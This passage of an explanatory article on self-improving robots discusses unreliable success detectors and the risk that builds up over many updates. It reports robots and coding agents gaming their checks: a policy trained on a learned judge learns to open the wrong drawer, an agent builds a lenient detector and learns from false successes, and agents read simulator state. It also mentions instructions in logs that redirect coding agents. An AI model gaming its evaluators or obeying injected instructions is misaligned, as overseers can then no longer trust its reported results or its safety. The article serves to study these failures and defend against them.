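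The robots learned to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes. One robot took more than an hour and a half to reach a nearly perfect score, and eight working in parallel took about 40 minutes. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count an attempt as successful if the robot manages the task within a fixed number of tries, here eight. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time on each would also reach 99%. Real retries are not independent, because the robot can respond to its last mistake, and the researchers count that recovery as part of the skill. This is reasonable for inserting a pin, but not for handling a pan of hot oil, where a single failure could injure someone.

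The pin experiment would fit L2, since the agents revised the training code and tested the result on the same task. Locking the success detector keeps an agent from editing it, but a policy can still learn to satisfy a faulty detector. If the detector accepted a pin resting on the rim of the hole, for example, training would reward the robot for leaving pins there.

### Learning to open the wrong drawer

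Success detectors make many mistakes. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) used 2,197 robot attempts to test 13 detectors that use vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, no detector scored above 0.60. Li and colleagues find that such detectors tend to err by accepting failures, and one accepted 61 of 101 failed attempts.

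*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge, a published model called Robometer that rates robot videos, to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and these wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

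The explanation uses the same kind of formula as the AgiBot policy update. Training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by e^(score/β), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. The constant β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The table uses the initial policy's results, each group's average score, and an illustrative β of 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | e^(score/β) | Share after |
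|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Opened the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Failed in another way | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Robometer scores opening the correct drawer slightly higher than opening the wrong one, but it scores both far above achieving nothing. Training therefore turns useless attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer openings. The real training runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong-drawer openings.

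On a real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training. In a kitchen, that drawer might hold knives. The usual checks missed this problem because the success rate went up and Robometer separates successes from failures well overall, since most failures are obvious.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs few resources. Before training, they run the initial policy a few hundred times, have people label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, seven of them in advance. Their repair puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its place, redraws the images and scores them again. With the repair, the rate on the real arm was 10.8%. However, the repair requires training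 in simulation, and the check only works for failures that someone has already thought of.

Another remedy, used in *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), is to compare each observed movement with the change expected in a successful attempt. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward, including on a real robot. *RynnValue* (2026) uses a learned model to score progress but leaves people to decide whether an attempt succeeded, which gives up some of the autonomy these systems aim for.

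Even training a robot on the true outcomes of its attempts can make its success detector less reliable. Li and colleagues describe a simulated robot that sometimes left an object hovering above a tray instead of putting it down. Training on true outcomes cut these failures from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the detector, a vision-language model, accepted half of the remaining failures as successes, up from 31% before the training, because more of them left the object where the detector could not see it well. A success detector therefore needs retesting after an update to the robot, even if the detector itself has not changed.

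Coding agents can exploit a test more directly. Li and colleagues cite a simulated experiment in which researchers disqualified two of an agent's solutions for reading the simulator's internal state or trying every possibility.

### An evaluator the robot cannot touch

A robot's verifier is part of the procedure it is supposed to check. If the robot is allowed to revise its verifier and that same verifier judges the revision, the easiest way for the robot to pass is to lower the standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore bar the improvement procedure from reading, training on or changing the outside evaluator's tests.

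The experimenters judge the new verifier by the robot's later performance, not by whether it accepts more updates. They let the robot improve once under the old verifier and once under the new one, then score the two resulting robots on the same outside tasks. If the new verifier has become too lenient, the robot that improved under it should do worse.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a robot can learn from false results without such a check. A coding agent in a simulated environment built its own detector for whether an object was in place and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The detector then reported 699 successes, of which about 636 (91%) were false. Each time it reported a success, it also ended the attempt and stored the result in memory as a fact, so the agent learned from the false successes. The agent's final score was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored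 15.5% and 23.6%.

A secret evaluator can still be inaccurate. If it judges camera images with the same kind of model as the robot, it may share the robot's errors. The evaluation in the drawer experiment worked because it read the drawers' positions from the simulator, which Robometer never saw. On a real robot, a sensor on the drawer or a person watching could provide this information. People also have to keep extending the tests for the evaluation to stay reliable, which limits how far the robot can improve without human help.

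### Keeping an update and letting it run

Zhou and colleagues separate accepting an update from releasing it. Acceptance means the robot keeps the change and builds later changes on it. Release is permission to run the new version on a physical robot, under stated conditions and with stated safeguards.

Suppose a robot learns a faster way to pass plates to a person. The new version scores higher, so the verifier accepts it as the starting point for more learning. But the maker might release it only for use inside a fence, with a dummy in place of the person, because no test has measured how hard the robot pushes when someone doesn't let go. Release can also come before acceptance, since a new version needs permission for a restricted trial before anyone has enough evidence to accept it.

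A new version must do more than beat the old one before it is released, because the old one may have been unsafe too. Zhou and colleagues also want the improvement procedure to be unable to change the safety rules or the means of stopping the robot. Coding agents read logs and outside text, which can contain instructions that redirect them, and such instructions must never be able to switch off an emergency stop.

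### Which evidence has to be renewed

Repeating every safety test after every update would take too long, and physical tests can themselves cause harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest working out which assumptions a change has broken and renewing only the evidence that relied on them. The table gives their list in plainer terms.

| What changes | Evidence so far | What to check before relying on it |
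|---|---|---|
| The policy adapts | Average harm stayed low in the tested conditions | Harm in old and current conditions, and during the learning itself |
| The policy moves to a new setting | Statistical limits that assume the settings correspond | Whether the tests cover the new setting, and whether states and actions still match |
| The robot's dynamics or software interfaces | A shield that works if its model is right | Sensor errors, motor limits, timing, and the robot's state when control changes hands |
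| The failure detector or recovery controller | A measured false-alarm rate, or learned estimates of danger | Missed hazards, delays, whether the detector's inputs still mean the same, and whether recovery is still possible |
| A model and controller with a proof | A proof for one family of changes | The protected rules, and the trials and later versions that the change leads to |
| Repeated selection among updates | Statistics that hold only if test reuse is controlled | The error rate over all rounds, with physical risk counted separately |

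One update can affect more than one row. If a household robot gets a new vision network, its policy may visit different states and its shield may receive different distances. A heavier gripper changes the braking distance even though the software stays the same.

Robots also need new tests when their behavior changes without a change in their weights. For example, the policy in *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts after deployment only through a memory of its earlier attempts and their rewards.

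### A thousand small risks

Each update can be very safe and the total risk still large. Let V₁ be the event that the robot breaks a safety rule while it runs its first update, V₂ the same for the second, and so on, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be upper limits on their probabilities. For two updates,

P(V₁ or V₂) = P(V₁) + P(V₂) − P(V₁ and V₂) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

Dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side larger, so the sum is a safe upper limit. Adding further updates one at a time gives the union bound for K updates:

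P(at least one violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

With 1,000 updates and a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 for each, the total risk is at most 1,000/100,000, or 1%. This limit holds even if the updates are not independent. If they were independent, the exact maximum would be 0.995%, which is only slightly lower.

A robot that updates every five minutes reaches 1,000 updates in three and a half days. In a year it makes about 105,000, which pushes the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A robot that updates weekly takes 19 years to reach 1,000 updates, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 per version is then much harder to meet because each version runs for a week instead of five minutes.

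The limits also have to match the robot's condition at the time of each update. Suppose engineers measured a risk of 1 in 100,000 per update on a new robot, but after 400 updates its brakes have worn enough to raise the real risk to 1 in 1,000. The risks of the remaining 600 updates add up to 60%, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one violation over the whole run is about 45%, while the original calculation still gives 1%. Learning can also make the limits wrong, because a new skill can take the robot to places where nobody measured the risk. Zhou and colleagues also count the risk from rejected updates, resets and recoveries, since a trial that fails its test can still hurt someone.

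Errors in the evidence also add up. If each limit comes from a separate test with 95% confidence, up to 50 of the 1,000 limits could be wrong on average. Physical tests alone could not support figures this small for every update, so most of the assurance would have to come from something that stays the same between updates, such as a shield whose assumptions engineers keep checking.

### The same test, again and again

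An acceptance test becomes less reliable each time its result influences the next update. Suppose a robot tries 1,000 changes that make no difference, so every version has a true success rate of 90%, and each version gets 100 test attempts. There is an 86% chance that at least one version will score 98 or better by luck. A procedure that keeps the highest scorer would then record a false improvement of at least eight percentage points.

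If the test uses the same scenes every time, the robot can also learn to do better on those scenes without improving on others. ReSkill, a system covered by Li and colleagues, kept finding revisions that did better on its eight development layouts but no better on other layouts. For such tasks, its makers then accepted a revision only if it also did better on separate layouts whose recordings the agents could not see.

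Hiding the recordings slows overfitting to the test but doesn't stop it, because each pass or fail still reveals something about the test. After enough rounds, the surviving updates are the ones that suit the hidden test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised the same concern about chat models. Zhou and colleagues recommend disclosing as little of the result as possible and using fresh tests or a statistical correction for the final judgement. Han and colleagues keep a concealed audit and never use its results to shape the updates being assessed.

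Fresh tests for a physical robot require new objects, new rooms and people's time. If the maker draws its test jobs at random from the fleet's work, it can stop using each sample after one release, at least when releases are monthly.

### One fault in every robot

The union bound limits the chance that something goes wrong, but not how many robots are involved when it does. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures have separate causes, such as a loose cable on one robot and a dirty lens on another, the fleet has a failure about every ten days, and two on the same day are rare. If all the risk instead comes from a flaw in the shared policy, and some condition, such as a new style of packaging, triggers it everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 robots fail together on one day in 10,000 and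 none fail on the other days. Over ten years, the chance of such a day is about 31%.

When one robot fails, people can send another, but a hospital whose robots have all stopped, or all started dropping trays, has no replacement. A long record without failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a thousand robots with the same flaw will all work perfectly as long as nothing triggers it.

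Robots that share what they learn are more likely to share the same faults. In the ENPIRE experiments, all eight robots used identical reward functions, so an error in one function would have misled them all. The agents began with different ideas for training, but they dropped the less successful ones and copied recipes from their peers. This speeds up learning but also removes the variety that might have exposed a mistake. ASPIRE's library has the same weakness, since every agent reads the same notes.

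A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. Zhou and colleagues warn that when one learned model both proposes actions and checks their safety, a single prediction error can affect both the proposal and the check. A shield that detects people with the policy's own vision network will miss anyone the policy misses. A separate distance sensor with a simple stopping rule is less capable but more likely to fail at a different time from the policy.

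A maker can also keep part of the fleet on an older policy, or on one trained from different data, so that a single trigger is less likely to stop the whole fleet. The maker then has to test and maintain two policies, which may still share a flaw if they learned from the same recordings. When one robot learns a skill in a customer's home, the maker can withhold the skill from the other robots until it has passed tests elsewhere, so that any mistake affects only that home.
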